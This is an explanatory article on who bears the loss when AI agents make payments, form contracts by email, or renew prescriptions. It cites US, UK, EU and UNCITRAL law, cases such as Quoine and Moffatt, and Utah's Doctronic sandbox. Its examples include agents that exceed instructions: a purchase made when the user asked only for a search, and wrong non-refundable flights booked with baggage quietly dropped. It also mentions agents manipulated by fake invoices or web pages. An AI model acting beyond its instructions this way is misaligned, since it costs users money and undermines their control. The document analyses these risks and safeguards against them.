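Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, explains the problem such records address. A user tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The user may have given the agent access to the retailer weeks earlier, and that access still works at checkout because the retailer doesn't know about the restriction.

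Luitel proposes sending the restriction along with the request. As with the delegation tokens South and colleagues propose, the user would approve a version of the instruction that software can check, and the retailer would check each purchase against it. Every company would record the same random reference number so that an investigator could match their records afterwards. AP2 provides part of this, but it does not determine who bears a loss, how long each company must keep its records, or how anyone retrieves them.

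### How long the money stays recoverable

Tokens and mandates act before or during a payment. Afterwards, the payment method largely determines whether the money can be recovered.

| Method | How the payer can recover the money | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| **Credit card** | Chargeback, if the charge was unauthorised or the merchant failed to deliver | Usually about 120 days under network rules |
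| **Debit card** | The same network process, with weaker legal rights behind it | Usually about 120 days |
| **Bank debit, where the merchant collects the money** | In the US, the bank returns unauthorised debits. For ordinary euro direct debits, it refunds the customer for any reason | 60 days in the US, eight weeks for euro debits |
| **Wire transfer** | The recipient's side has to cooperate | No general right once the recipient's bank accepts it |
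| **Instant payment** | The recipient has to agree, except in some fraud cases | No general right after the first few seconds |
| **Cryptocurrency** | The recipient has to send it back | No right once the network confirms it |

The same $500 hotel deposit can therefore belong in different reversibility classes. If the agent pays by card for a room with free cancellation, the deposit is compensable (R2). A wire transfer is R3 because recovery depends on the hotel's goodwill. Cryptocurrency sent to an address whose owner nobody can identify is R4.

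Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom criminals trick into sending instant payments, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule doesn't cover a bad purchase from an honest business. Euro-area banks must check that the recipient's name matches the account before they send an instant payment. This can stop an agent from paying the wrong company, but not from ordering the wrong thing.

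An irreversible payment can still be safe if it is small enough. The data service CoinGecko charges agents one cent per request in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. An agent with $5 in its wallet can't lose more than $5, and the time a person would need to approve 500 such requests is worth far more than that.

### What the law counts as unauthorised

The main consumer rules give generous protection against unauthorised payments.

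| Rules | What they cover | Most a customer normally loses | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US Regulation E** | Debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumer accounts | $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it, otherwise $500 | 60 days from the statement, after which further losses have no cap |
| **US Regulation Z** | Credit cards | $50 | 60 days from the statement to dispute a billing error |
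| **UK Payment Services Regulations 2017** | Cards and bank transfers | £35 | 13 months |
| **EU Payment Services Directive (PSD2)** | Cards and bank transfers | €50 | 13 months |

In the UK and EU, customers lose this protection if they acted fraudulently, and usually if they were grossly negligent. Regulation E does not cover most wire transfers.

For agents, the important term is "unauthorised". Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it "without actual authority" and the customer got no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by a person the customer gave the card or login to. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed. The customer is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person no longer has permission.

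That example is a problem for anyone who gives an agent their bank login. An agent is not a legal person, but the company that runs it is, so a bank could argue that the customer gave the login to that company. It could also argue that the agent is only a tool and the customer made the transfer. If either argument succeeded, the customer whose agent bought a shirt when asked only to search for one would have no claim under Regulation E.

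Regulation Z uses a different test for credit cards. A charge is authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the cardholder's conduct gave the merchant good reason to believe the purchase was allowed. A retailer who receives a valid token from an agent the cardholder set up has a fairly good case for apparent authority, even if the cardholder had privately forbidden the purchase. That case would be much weaker if the retailer had also received the restriction, which gives cardholders a practical reason to want mandates.

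Under UK and EU law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the bank. This rule suits delegation because a standing instruction to an agent could count as consent to a series. It also suggests that limits agreed with the bank carry more legal weight than limits known only to the agent's provider. If a payment breaks a limit that is part of the agreed consent, the payer can argue that it was unauthorised and that the bank owes a refund.

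EU law also limits delegation. For most online payments, the bank must check the payer's identity in a way that ties the approval to a specific amount and payee. A fingerprint scan for each purchase can meet this requirement, but advance approval of whatever the agent later finds does not, unless the payment is exempt, as some low-value payments are.

Credit cards also offer more protection when the problem is with the goods. Regulation Z lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Within limits on price and distance, it also lets the cardholder raise a complaint about the merchant against the bank. In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the card lender jointly liable for a merchant's breach of contract or misrepresentation on items priced above £100 and up to £30,000. Neither Regulation E nor section 75 gives debit card users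 equivalent protection, so they rely on the card networks' own rules. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a November banking conference discussed this difference and the problem that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper asked for.

### A $5,000 holiday on the wrong weekend

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

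Suppose the family wanted the weekend of 11 June, but the agent paid $2,600 for flights on 18 June and $1,700 for a hotel with free cancellation. Cancelling the hotel returns the $1,700. With the $700 the agent never spent, the family has $2,400 left, so buying the right flights at the same price would put the holiday over budget. The residual loss is $2,600 plus the time spent sorting out the mistake.

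The family could try several ways to recover the fare:

- **Report an unauthorised payment.** This fails if a parent approved the flights on screen, because the approval record shows the purchase. It will probably also fail if they approved a $5,000 budget in advance and the flights fell within it.
- **Dispute the charge as not delivered as agreed.** The airline agreed to fly them on 18 June and is ready to do so.
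- **Claim against the card lender for the merchant's breach.** The lender's liability depends on the airline having done something wrong, and it hasn't.
- **Claim a refund for an unexpectedly large payment.** UK and EU law allow this for some payments that a merchant starts, if the payer did not know the exact amount. Here the amount was within budget, and only the date was wrong.
- **Use the right to cancel online purchases.** The UK and EU give consumers 14 days to cancel many online purchases, but this right does not extend to flights or to hotel rooms booked for specific dates.

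In the US, the best hope of undoing a mistaken flight booking is a Department of Transportation rule. For flights booked at least seven days ahead, airlines must either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or allow free cancellation for 24 hours after booking. Most allow cancellation. The rule doesn't apply to travel agencies, so it matters whether the AI agent books directly with the airline. If it does, and immediately sends the family the dates, they have a day to notice a mistake and cancel before they lose the money.

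The missing bags might be easier to dispute than the wrong date. If the airline's agent hid the change, the family could claim misrepresentation or incorrect delivery. But if the new terms were plain and the family's agent accepted them anyway, the bags are as hard to dispute as the date. The next section, on contract law, covers whether the contract itself could be set aside for a mistake.

Signed mandates would help with only some of this. Suppose the intent mandate covers "a long weekend in June" for up to $5,000, and the cart mandate lists flights on 18 June for $2,600. Both signatures are valid and the purchase meets every condition, so the records would help the airline more than the family. Wagman notes that a signature can prove what a user authorised, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in their interest or was free of outside incentives.

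The family could have put more conditions in the mandate. Software can easily check "depart on 11 June" or Wagman's example, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", and either would have stopped the purchase. "Near the beach" is harder to check, since the family would have to decide beforehand whether it means five minutes away or 20. Whether to give up checked bags for a lower fare depends on the price and on what they plan to pack. No list of conditions will cover every such choice, and writing a very long one would take about as much time as booking the trip.

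Banks face a similar limit. PYMNTS's *Fed’s Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate* (2026) reports that AI is forcing them to add a layer to their usual check that the payer is authorized. The expanded check could confirm that the agent belongs to the customer and may spend $2,600 on flights, but the bank still wouldn't know which weekend the family wanted to travel.

### The case for making the user pay

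Several large US banks say customers should answer for an agent's payments as if they had made them personally. Under terms that took effect on 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo may treat requests from an outside AI tool "as if they came directly from you" and may block some tools, according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that other large banks tightened their terms at about the same time, while building their own AI assistants. Citi holds customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*.

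Good arguments support this position. The user chose the agent, gave it access, wrote the instructions and benefits when it works. The bank sees only a valid request and can't tell whether the agent misunderstood the user or the user changed their mind. If banks had to refund every purchase that a customer blamed on an agent, some people would blame the agent for purchases they regretted. Someone who gives a human assistant the wrong date for a flight doesn't expect the bank to pay for the ticket.

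These arguments are strongest when the user approved the exact purchase, as ChatGPT Wallet requires, and weaker when the agent ignored clear instructions the user gave in advance. The user could have prevented that error only by watching every step, which would defeat the purpose of delegating. The arguments are also better reasons to spare the bank from the loss than to spare the company that built the agent. According to the PYMNTS report on the November conference, an enforcement lawyer from New York wanted the companies that supply AI agents to pay when an agent goes beyond what the user told it to do.

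The case for holding customers liable is even weaker after a hack. The commentary to Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it obtained the customer's card or login through fraud or robbery. The statute behind the regulation forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, so a bank's terms can't remove this protection where it applies. A bank could, however, dispute whether it applies to a hijacked agent. California is examining whether bank terms unfairly shift losses caused by AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

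*When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the UK law firm Ashfords, proposes deciding who bears the loss by looking at the quality of the permissions and safeguards and at how each party behaved. It rejects putting all the risk on either side. Few users would trust an agent with money if they bore the risk of every payment the system technically permitted, and useful services might cost too much to run if providers paid for every unexpected outcome. Ashfords' approach is fairer than either rule, but it makes disputes slower and less predictable, and few people would go through one over a $30 purchase.

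### Bills and consultations

US Senator Mark Warner of Virginia published a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026. It aims to create a federal registry of trusted agents that would have to act like fiduciaries, meaning in the user's interest, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. 蕃新聞's *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission would set security and identity standards and certify independent bodies to vet agent providers. Online platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers would have to let users choose at least one approved agent, which would probably affect Amazon's ban on outside shopping agents.

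Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. Luitel explains that it covers agents that act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way, and generally requires them to keep real-time records of their actions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority. The bill would not expressly require records that connect one company's systems to another's, so the shirt buyer might still have three accurate records that don't settle the dispute. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, Warner would have to reintroduce it.

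In a draft paper from February 2026, NIST asks how an agent can prove its authority and connect it to a person. The first stage of this work would cover agents that operate inside organisations and leave consumers' shopping agents for later.

In its July 2026 consultation on payment services, the UK government asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised transactions need to change for payments by AI agents. A separate government plan for AI in financial services describes uncertainty about liability, consent and fraud as a material barrier to adoption.

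Ashfords suggests some cases that new rules would have to cover. An agent might pay a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update, or choose a fraudulent merchant because of manipulated web pages. After a model update, an agent might interpret an old instruction differently. A company's agent might pay an invoice that matches the purchase order while the company is still disputing the goods. All of these payments could pass the bank's checks. To resolve a dispute over one, someone would need to know the instruction, the permissions in force and the information the agent relied on, and Ashfords wants providers to keep that evidence. These records would reveal a lot about how people spend their money, so providers would have to protect them.

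### Which payments to delegate

Under the expected-loss rule, with the earlier figures of a 2% error rate and 25 cents per review, requiring approval is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $16 after refunds, assuming the reviewer catches 80% of errors. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the threshold rises to about $92. Because these thresholds apply to the loss after refunds, a $200 coat with free returns may need no approval while a $60 concert ticket does.

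| Payment | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Returnable goods from a familiar shop, by credit card, under a monthly cap | Run alone | A return recovers most of the price, and the cap limits repeated errors |
| Tiny charges from a prepaid balance | Run alone | The agent can't lose more than the balance |
| An invoice that matches an approved order and a known bank account, scheduled several days ahead | Run alone, but notify someone | A person can cancel before the money leaves |
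| Non-refundable travel or tickets, and custom-made goods | Ask for approval | The purchase is the commit point, and card protections don't cover a wrong choice |
| A new subscription or free trial | Ask for approval | A $12 monthly fee comes to $432 over three years |
| A first purchase from an unfamiliar merchant | Ask for approval | A promised refund is only as good as the merchant |
| A wire, instant payment or cryptocurrency transfer to a new recipient | Withhold | Recovery usually depends on the recipient, who may be a criminal |
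| A change to a payee's bank details or to the agent's own spending limit | Withhold | One error affects every later payment |

When a purchase needs approval, the screen should show the date, the refund terms and the user's original request next to the total. A user who sees "weekend of 11 June" directly above "departs 18 June" has a reasonable chance of noticing that the agent chose the wrong date.

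Human approval is not enough to make transfers to new recipients safe, because the person approving often can't tell that anything is wrong. If a fake invoice leads the agent to a criminal's account, the approval screen will show a plausible company name and the expected amount. The agent can still prepare the payment, but a person should get the account details from a source the agent didn't supply, such as by calling a phone number already on file, and send the money from the bank's own app.

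## Contracts and signatures

An agent with no access to a bank account can still commit its principal to spending money. A contract usually forms when one side accepts the other's offer, often weeks before anyone pays, and most contracts need no signature. Courts judge acceptance by how a message would look to a reasonable recipient, whatever the sender meant. An agent that can send email from a company's account can therefore bind the company.

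### How an email can bind before any signature

Suppose a café chain's AI purchasing agent is emailing a coffee roaster. The roaster writes, "We can supply 200 kg a month at €15 a kilo for twelve months. Shall we go ahead?" The agent replies, "Yes, please go ahead and send the paperwork." That reply has probably created a €36,000 contract, which the paperwork would only record. The chain could argue that both sides meant to wait for signatures, but nothing in the emails supports this.

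Some contracts need a signed document, including most US sales of goods for $500 or more, but an email can meet that requirement. The official comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute for US states, explain that a name in an email can be a signature if the sender meant it as one. In *Neocleous v. Rees* (2019), an English judge held that a solicitor had signed a contract for land through the footer that the email software added automatically. In 2023, a Saskatchewan court held that a farmer had accepted and signed a contract to sell flax by texting a thumbs-up emoji, and that he owed about C$82,000 for failing to deliver.

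The usual protection against an unintended contract is to state in every message that neither side has a contract until a named person signs. English businesses do this by writing "subject to contract". The email software should add the statement, since the agent might leave it out. Even then, if a business starts taking deliveries before anyone signs, a court may find that its conduct created a contract.

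### What the statutes settle

UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An agent and a person can also form one, for example when the person clicks "I agree" knowing that this will complete the purchase. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

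Other sections rule out some likely excuses. Section 9 treats an order from a person's electronic agent as that person's act. Under section 15, a message counts as received once it reaches the right system, even if nobody knows it is there. If the café chain's contract lets the roaster announce price rises by email, a notice in a mailbox that only the agent reads would still count as received.

The drafters mostly had preset programs in mind, such as software that reorders stock when it runs low. They also foresaw programs that might "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to courts to extend the definition to them. UETA applies only where both sides have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct. It leaves the terms and validity of the contract to ordinary law.

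The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, U.S. Code) prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't specify when an action is attributable, so other law has to settle that question, which is the hardest part of many disputes.

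The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2024) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have no such agreement, the actions are attributed to whoever uses the system to take them, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under article 10, a party cannot use automation as an excuse for breaking a legal rule.

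The accompanying guide from UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors for identifying the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If the café chain subscribes to another company's purchasing agent, the chain is probably the user, even though the other company runs the software. Any claim the chain has against that company is a separate matter.

The Model Law is still new. In May 2026, UNCITRAL (2026) was compiling the law's provisions with those of five older texts on electronic commerce. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate effort to help Commonwealth countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts.

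### Actual and apparent authority

These statutes treat software as a tool. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, starts from what the principal allowed. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain that actual authority covers what the principal asked for and whatever the agent reasonably understands the request to include. In their example, an assistant must get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning and chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The employer never mentioned price, but given the urgency, the assistant probably had authority to spend $150.

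Apparent authority protects outsiders. Suppose a café chain tells suppliers that its purchasing manager handles all orders, but privately limits the manager to €10,000. If the manager agrees to a €36,000 contract with a coffee roaster, the chain must honor it, because its own statement led the roaster to believe that the manager could agree to it.

In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood expect apparent authority to matter for AI agents because the other side rarely sees the user's instructions. In their example, a bar manager tells a distributor that she can sign for new products. Her word alone is not enough, because the distributor's belief has to rest on something the bar did, such as making her the manager. Likewise, an AI agent's message saying "I am authorised to accept" should carry little weight by itself, but the company's decision to give the agent its purchasing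 address is much better evidence.

A principal can also ratify an unauthorised contract afterwards. If the chain learns about the €36,000 deal and keeps using the beans without objecting, it will struggle to argue that nobody had authority to order them.

The choice between the tool approach and the agency approach can decide a case. If the agent is only a tool, the user is responsible by default for everything it does and needs a separate defence, such as mistake or fraud. Under agency law, an unauthorised contract doesn't bind the user unless the other side reasonably believed the agent had authority or the user ratified the contract. Suppose the roaster has seen a signed mandate with a €10,000 limit and still accepts the agent's €36,000 order. Under agency law, the chain has a simple defence, which is that the roaster knew the limit. Under the tool approach, the chain would have to argue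 that the mandate was part of the agreed procedure, or that the roaster knew the order was a mistake. UNCITRAL's guide is compatible with both approaches, since article 7 doesn't displace the law of agency.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether someone validly granted that authority. For example, an employee who can give an agent access to the purchasing system may have no power to commit the company to a three-year contract.

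### Does agency law fit software?

Desai and Riedl argue that agency law is a useful guide to what can go wrong but shouldn't apply directly to software. The legal relationship depends on mutual consent, which software can't give. It also relies on penalties, such as personal liability and lost pay, which don't deter software.

They propose instead to look for technical solutions to the problems that agency law identifies. They rely heavily on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed formats through which programs exchange requests. An agent can order through a shop's API only in the way the shop allows, and the shop's software then checks the payment with a bank.

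In one example, a historian asks an agent to buy works on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that two sellers' pricing programs have bid up to $24 million and tries to buy it. The historian's card company declines the charge, and the agent reports that the purchase failed.

Desai and Riedl think software could follow some rules of agency law more faithfully than people do. A human agent may hide that they represent someone else, whereas a shop's API can refuse any order that doesn't identify the principal. They also want developers to train software agents in the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put the principal's interests first, because the standard theory of software agents has no equivalent duty.

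Other scholars take the comparison with human agents further. Jonathan Zittrain wants society to take the legal and social sense of "agent" seriously, and warns of errors such as an order for a thousand pizzas. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin want the law to ascribe intentions to AI programs, although they too look for the people responsible. Samir Chopra and Laurence White concluded in 2011 that the law would eventually need to recognize sufficiently independent software as a legal person. Desai and Riedl fear that personhood would let companies avoid liability by blaming their programs. This is a strong objection to personhood, but a court could apply the rules on authority without treating the software as a person.

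The $24 million book is also a weak test of existing safeguards, because a card limit would stop that purchase but not one below the limit. A declined card doesn't always cancel the contract. Many online shops accept an order only when they take payment or ship the goods, but a supplier that accepts by email and sends an invoice later may have a claim for the price. No bank checks that email, and an agent that uses a web browser can click the same buttons as a person. Desai and Riedl's argument is much more convincing for online shopping than for contracts between businesses.

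Stern and Greenwood suggest that the company providing the AI agent could itself be the user's legal agent. Unlike software, a company can consent, owe duties and pay damages. Whether the company is the user's legal agent depends partly on its terms of service, and many companies will be reluctant to accept a duty to put each user's interests first.

### When the agent makes the mistake

Section 10 of UETA, which covers errors, helps fewer users of AI agents than it might seem to. It treats these three mistaken orders differently, though each is for 1,000 items instead of 100.

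| What happened | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|
| A person typed 1,000 on a shop's automated site, which gave no chance to correct it | Cancel, by promptly reporting the error and following the shop's instructions for returning the goods, provided the buyer hasn't benefited from them |
| The buyer's software changed 100 to 1,000, and the seller skipped a checking procedure both had agreed to use | Cancel, if the procedure would have caught the error and the buyer followed it |
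| The buyer's own AI agent ordered 1,000, and the parties had agreed on no checking procedure | Rely on the contract and the ordinary law of mistake |

Stern and Greenwood read the first rule more broadly, as letting users reverse a transaction if their own agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. But the rule covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Comments by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explain that an electronic agent's own error falls under the other rules. A user who mistyped an instruction might seek to reverse the transaction by arguing that the shopping agent belongs to the company running it, but a user who gave the right instruction and got the wrong result has a much weaker argument.

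Under the ordinary US law of mistake, a party can undo a contract because of its own error if the error concerned a basic assumption, made the deal materially worse for that party, and was not a risk that party bore. In addition, either the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. In Stern and Greenwood's example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for someone attending a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake. If the agent had mentioned the Texas conference in the reservation, the traveller would have a better case, but she would still have to show that she didn't accept the risk of such errors by using the agent.

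UNCITRAL's article 8, which countries may leave out, addresses such cases more directly. The other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the café chain's agent ordered 20,000 kg of coffee a month and the roaster knew the chain had six cafés, the chain would have a good case. If the agent ordered 200 kg instead of the 120 kg the chain needed, the chain would probably lose, because 200 kg looks like an ordinary order.

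### Quoine: whose knowledge counts

*Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in February 2020, shows how hard it can be to prove that the other side knew. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with automated software. On 19 April 2017, an oversight by Quoine cut part of the exchange off from outside market prices. The exchange's software then wrongly treated some customers who had traded with borrowed money as unable to cover their loans, and bought ether for them at the best price available.

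The best price came from B2C2, whose programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the software lacked market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the customers paid B2C2 about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market value. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible.

B2C2 sued and won its contract claim by four judges to one. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a fundamental mistake. This defence required B2C2 to have known about the mistake. A program has no knowledge in the legal sense, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew from writing the software until the trades. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 and had not expected it to be used to exploit anyone's error. The majority also found that the customers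 were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of their contracts.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the error obvious. B2C2 lost its separate claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust. The trial judge had also refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin, whose price had risen enormously, and left the damages to be decided later.

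The majority's test in *Quoine* suits software that always gives the same output for the same input. A language model may offer a price that nobody at the company using it chose or even considered. While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a rule that would infer a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but dropped it and left the issue to judges. *Quoine* doesn't settle whether a supplier "knew" of a buyer's mistake because the supplier's agent had written in its log that the order looked wrong, and a court might one day have to decide that.

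### Moffatt: a wrong statement without a new contract

A company can also owe money because its chatbot gave a false answer, even if the chatbot agreed to nothing. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told a passenger whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page saying that the airline didn't give this discount after travel. He paid about C$1,640 for the return trip and applied afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

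The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate and the passenger had reasonably relied on an inaccurate one. Air Canada argued that he could have checked the linked page, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was more accurate than another. It awarded him C$650.88 for the difference in fares, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

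*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts. It concerns a wrong answer about a ticket the passenger bought himself, and it does not establish that a chatbot can agree to a discount on an airline's behalf. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues cited *Moffatt* and *Mobley v. Workday* on a deployer's responsibility for automated conduct. In *Mobley*, a 2024 decision, a California federal court allowed a claim that a company supplying AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. Neither case decided whether an AI agent had formed a contract. *Quoine* is closer to that issue, but its trades took place in 2017, before companies used language models to negotiate.

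### Acts that need a person or a special form

Some documents need a particular person's signature, a witness, or an official. An agent can usually prepare the text, but it cannot sign, witness, or certify the document.

| Act | Jurisdiction | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| **Will** | England and Wales | The person making it signs, or directs someone else to sign in their presence, before two witnesses |
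| **Will without a notary** | Germany | The person writes the whole text by hand and signs it |
| **Deed signed by an individual** | England and Wales | A witness is present at the signing and also signs |
| **Contract to sell land** | Germany | A notary records it |
| **Dismissal of an employee** | Germany | The employer signs on paper, because an electronic signature is not valid |
| **Notarised document** | United States | A notary checks the signer's identity, in person or, in many states, by video |
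| **Affidavit** | United States | The person swears to the facts before an official authorised to take oaths |

The law may require a person for acts such as swearing an oath, because someone who lies in an affidavit can go to prison for perjury. An agent can type the same words without that risk. UETA and E-SIGN let officials sign electronically when they notarize documents or administer oaths, but neither law removes the need for the official. In one example in UETA's comments, a buyer swears that goods were defective while a court clerk is in the same room.

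The U.S. Code excludes wills, family law, court documents, eviction notices and notices that end someone's health insurance from E-SIGN's general rule that electronic records are valid. Other laws determine what form these records must take, and the exclusions do not ban the use of AI. A state may still accept an electronic will, and a landlord may still use an agent to draft an eviction notice that the landlord then prints and serves.

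### A supplier contract, step by step

The café chain could divide the work on its coffee contract as follows.

| Step | Legal effect | Way out | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft** | None until someone sends it | Delete it | Agent |
| **Compare offers** | None | Compare again | Agent |
| **Negotiate** | An offer lets the roaster create a contract by accepting | Withdraw the offer before the roaster accepts, where the law allows | Agent, within price limits and with the "no contract until signed" sentence |
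| **Accept** | Usually the **commit point** | Mistake in rare cases, or a termination clause | Person |
| **Sign** | Records the contract, or creates it if the parties agreed to wait for signatures | The same | Person |
| **Renew** | Silence may extend the contract for another year | Give notice before the deadline | Agent warns, person decides |

Negotiation is riskier than it appears. If the agent writes "We'll take 200 kg at €14", the roaster can create a contract by replying "Agreed". Some legal systems also make the sender keep an offer open for a time. The agent might reveal the highest price the chain would pay, and it cannot take that back. It is safer to withhold that price from the agent and have separate software block offers above a limit set below it.

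Suppose a café chain's agent signs a one-year contract with a coffee roaster. It bases the order on a busy December and agrees to 200 kg a month when the cafés need 120 kg. The extra 80 kg costs €1,200 a month, or €14,400 over the year if the chain can't use or resell it. The chain can't cancel within 14 days as a consumer could, because it is a business. It probably can't escape the contract by claiming mistake either, since the roaster had no reason to doubt the figure. If the contract allows termination on three months' notice and someone spots the error at once, the loss falls to about €3,600.

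At the 2% error rate used earlier, the expected loss is €288 without the termination clause and €72 with it. Having a manager spend 15 minutes checking the quantity costs about €8 at €30 an hour. If the manager catches 80% of such errors, the check saves about €230 without the clause and €58 with it, so it is worth doing in both cases.

At renewal, doing nothing may be the costly mistake. Many supplier contracts renew automatically unless one side gives notice, perhaps 60 days before the end. If the agent files the reminder away and nobody sees it, the chain owes another €36,000. The agent should warn two people well before the deadline. If neither answers, it should usually send the notice for something as easy to replace as coffee, but not for a scarce part that only one factory makes.

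The chain can delegate more once a person has signed a framework contract, which fixes the price and general terms for later orders. The agent could then place monthly orders of up to, say, 150 kg. The contract could also state that a larger order has no effect until a named manager confirms it from an account the agent can't use. The roaster would know the limit of the agent's authority. If the roaster shipped 200 kg without waiting for the manager, the chain could refuse the order without having to prove a mistake.

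## Prescriptions and other medical decisions

A prescription gives a pharmacist legal permission to dispense a drug, and only licensed people may legally give that permission. An agent with a payment token can buy running shoes because anyone may buy them, but a state had to agree not to enforce its licensing laws before an AI system could renew a prescription by itself.

Prescribing mistakes are also harder to undo than most purchasing mistakes. A doctor can cancel a prescription until the patient collects the drug, and the patient can stop taking it later, but each dose is irreversible once swallowed. A 30-day supply works a little like a spending cap, because it limits how many wrong doses the patient can take before someone reviews the prescription.

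### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a "regulatory sandbox", in which the state temporarily waives rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. Doctronic, a telehealth company with a medical chatbot, began renewing prescriptions under this programme in January 2026. The terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, the parties had signed in October 2025.

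Under the agreement, the state's licensing division won't act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals. It also won't discipline a Doctronic doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. Patients keep their right to sue. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose.

A patient whose blood pressure prescription has run out would go through these steps:

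1. The patient opens a free account, and an outside identity service confirms who they are.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient. If it can't, it declines the request.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.
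4. The AI interviews the patient about the drug and dose, the condition it treats, whether it works, side effects, other medicines, recent illnesses and tests, allergies, and symptoms.
5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal for the patient's pharmacy. If the case is complex, contradictory or worrying, it escalates to a doctor.
6. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

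The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Medical Economics (2026) puts the fee at $4 per renewal.

The early steps are good at confirming that the prescription exists and belongs to this patient, but less good at showing whether the patient should still be taking the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a hospital doctor may have stopped a drug while the old prescription still looks active in the pharmacy record. The AI then depends on the patient to mention the change, and some patients will forget or not know. A pharmacy record also lacks blood test results and blood pressure readings.

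### The drugs it may renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs. Many are common long-term treatments, such as amlodipine for blood pressure, atorvastatin for cholesterol, metformin for diabetes and sertraline for depression. The list also includes contraceptives and over-the-counter products, such as ibuprofen and melatonin. It leaves out controlled drugs, injections, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the memorandum, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

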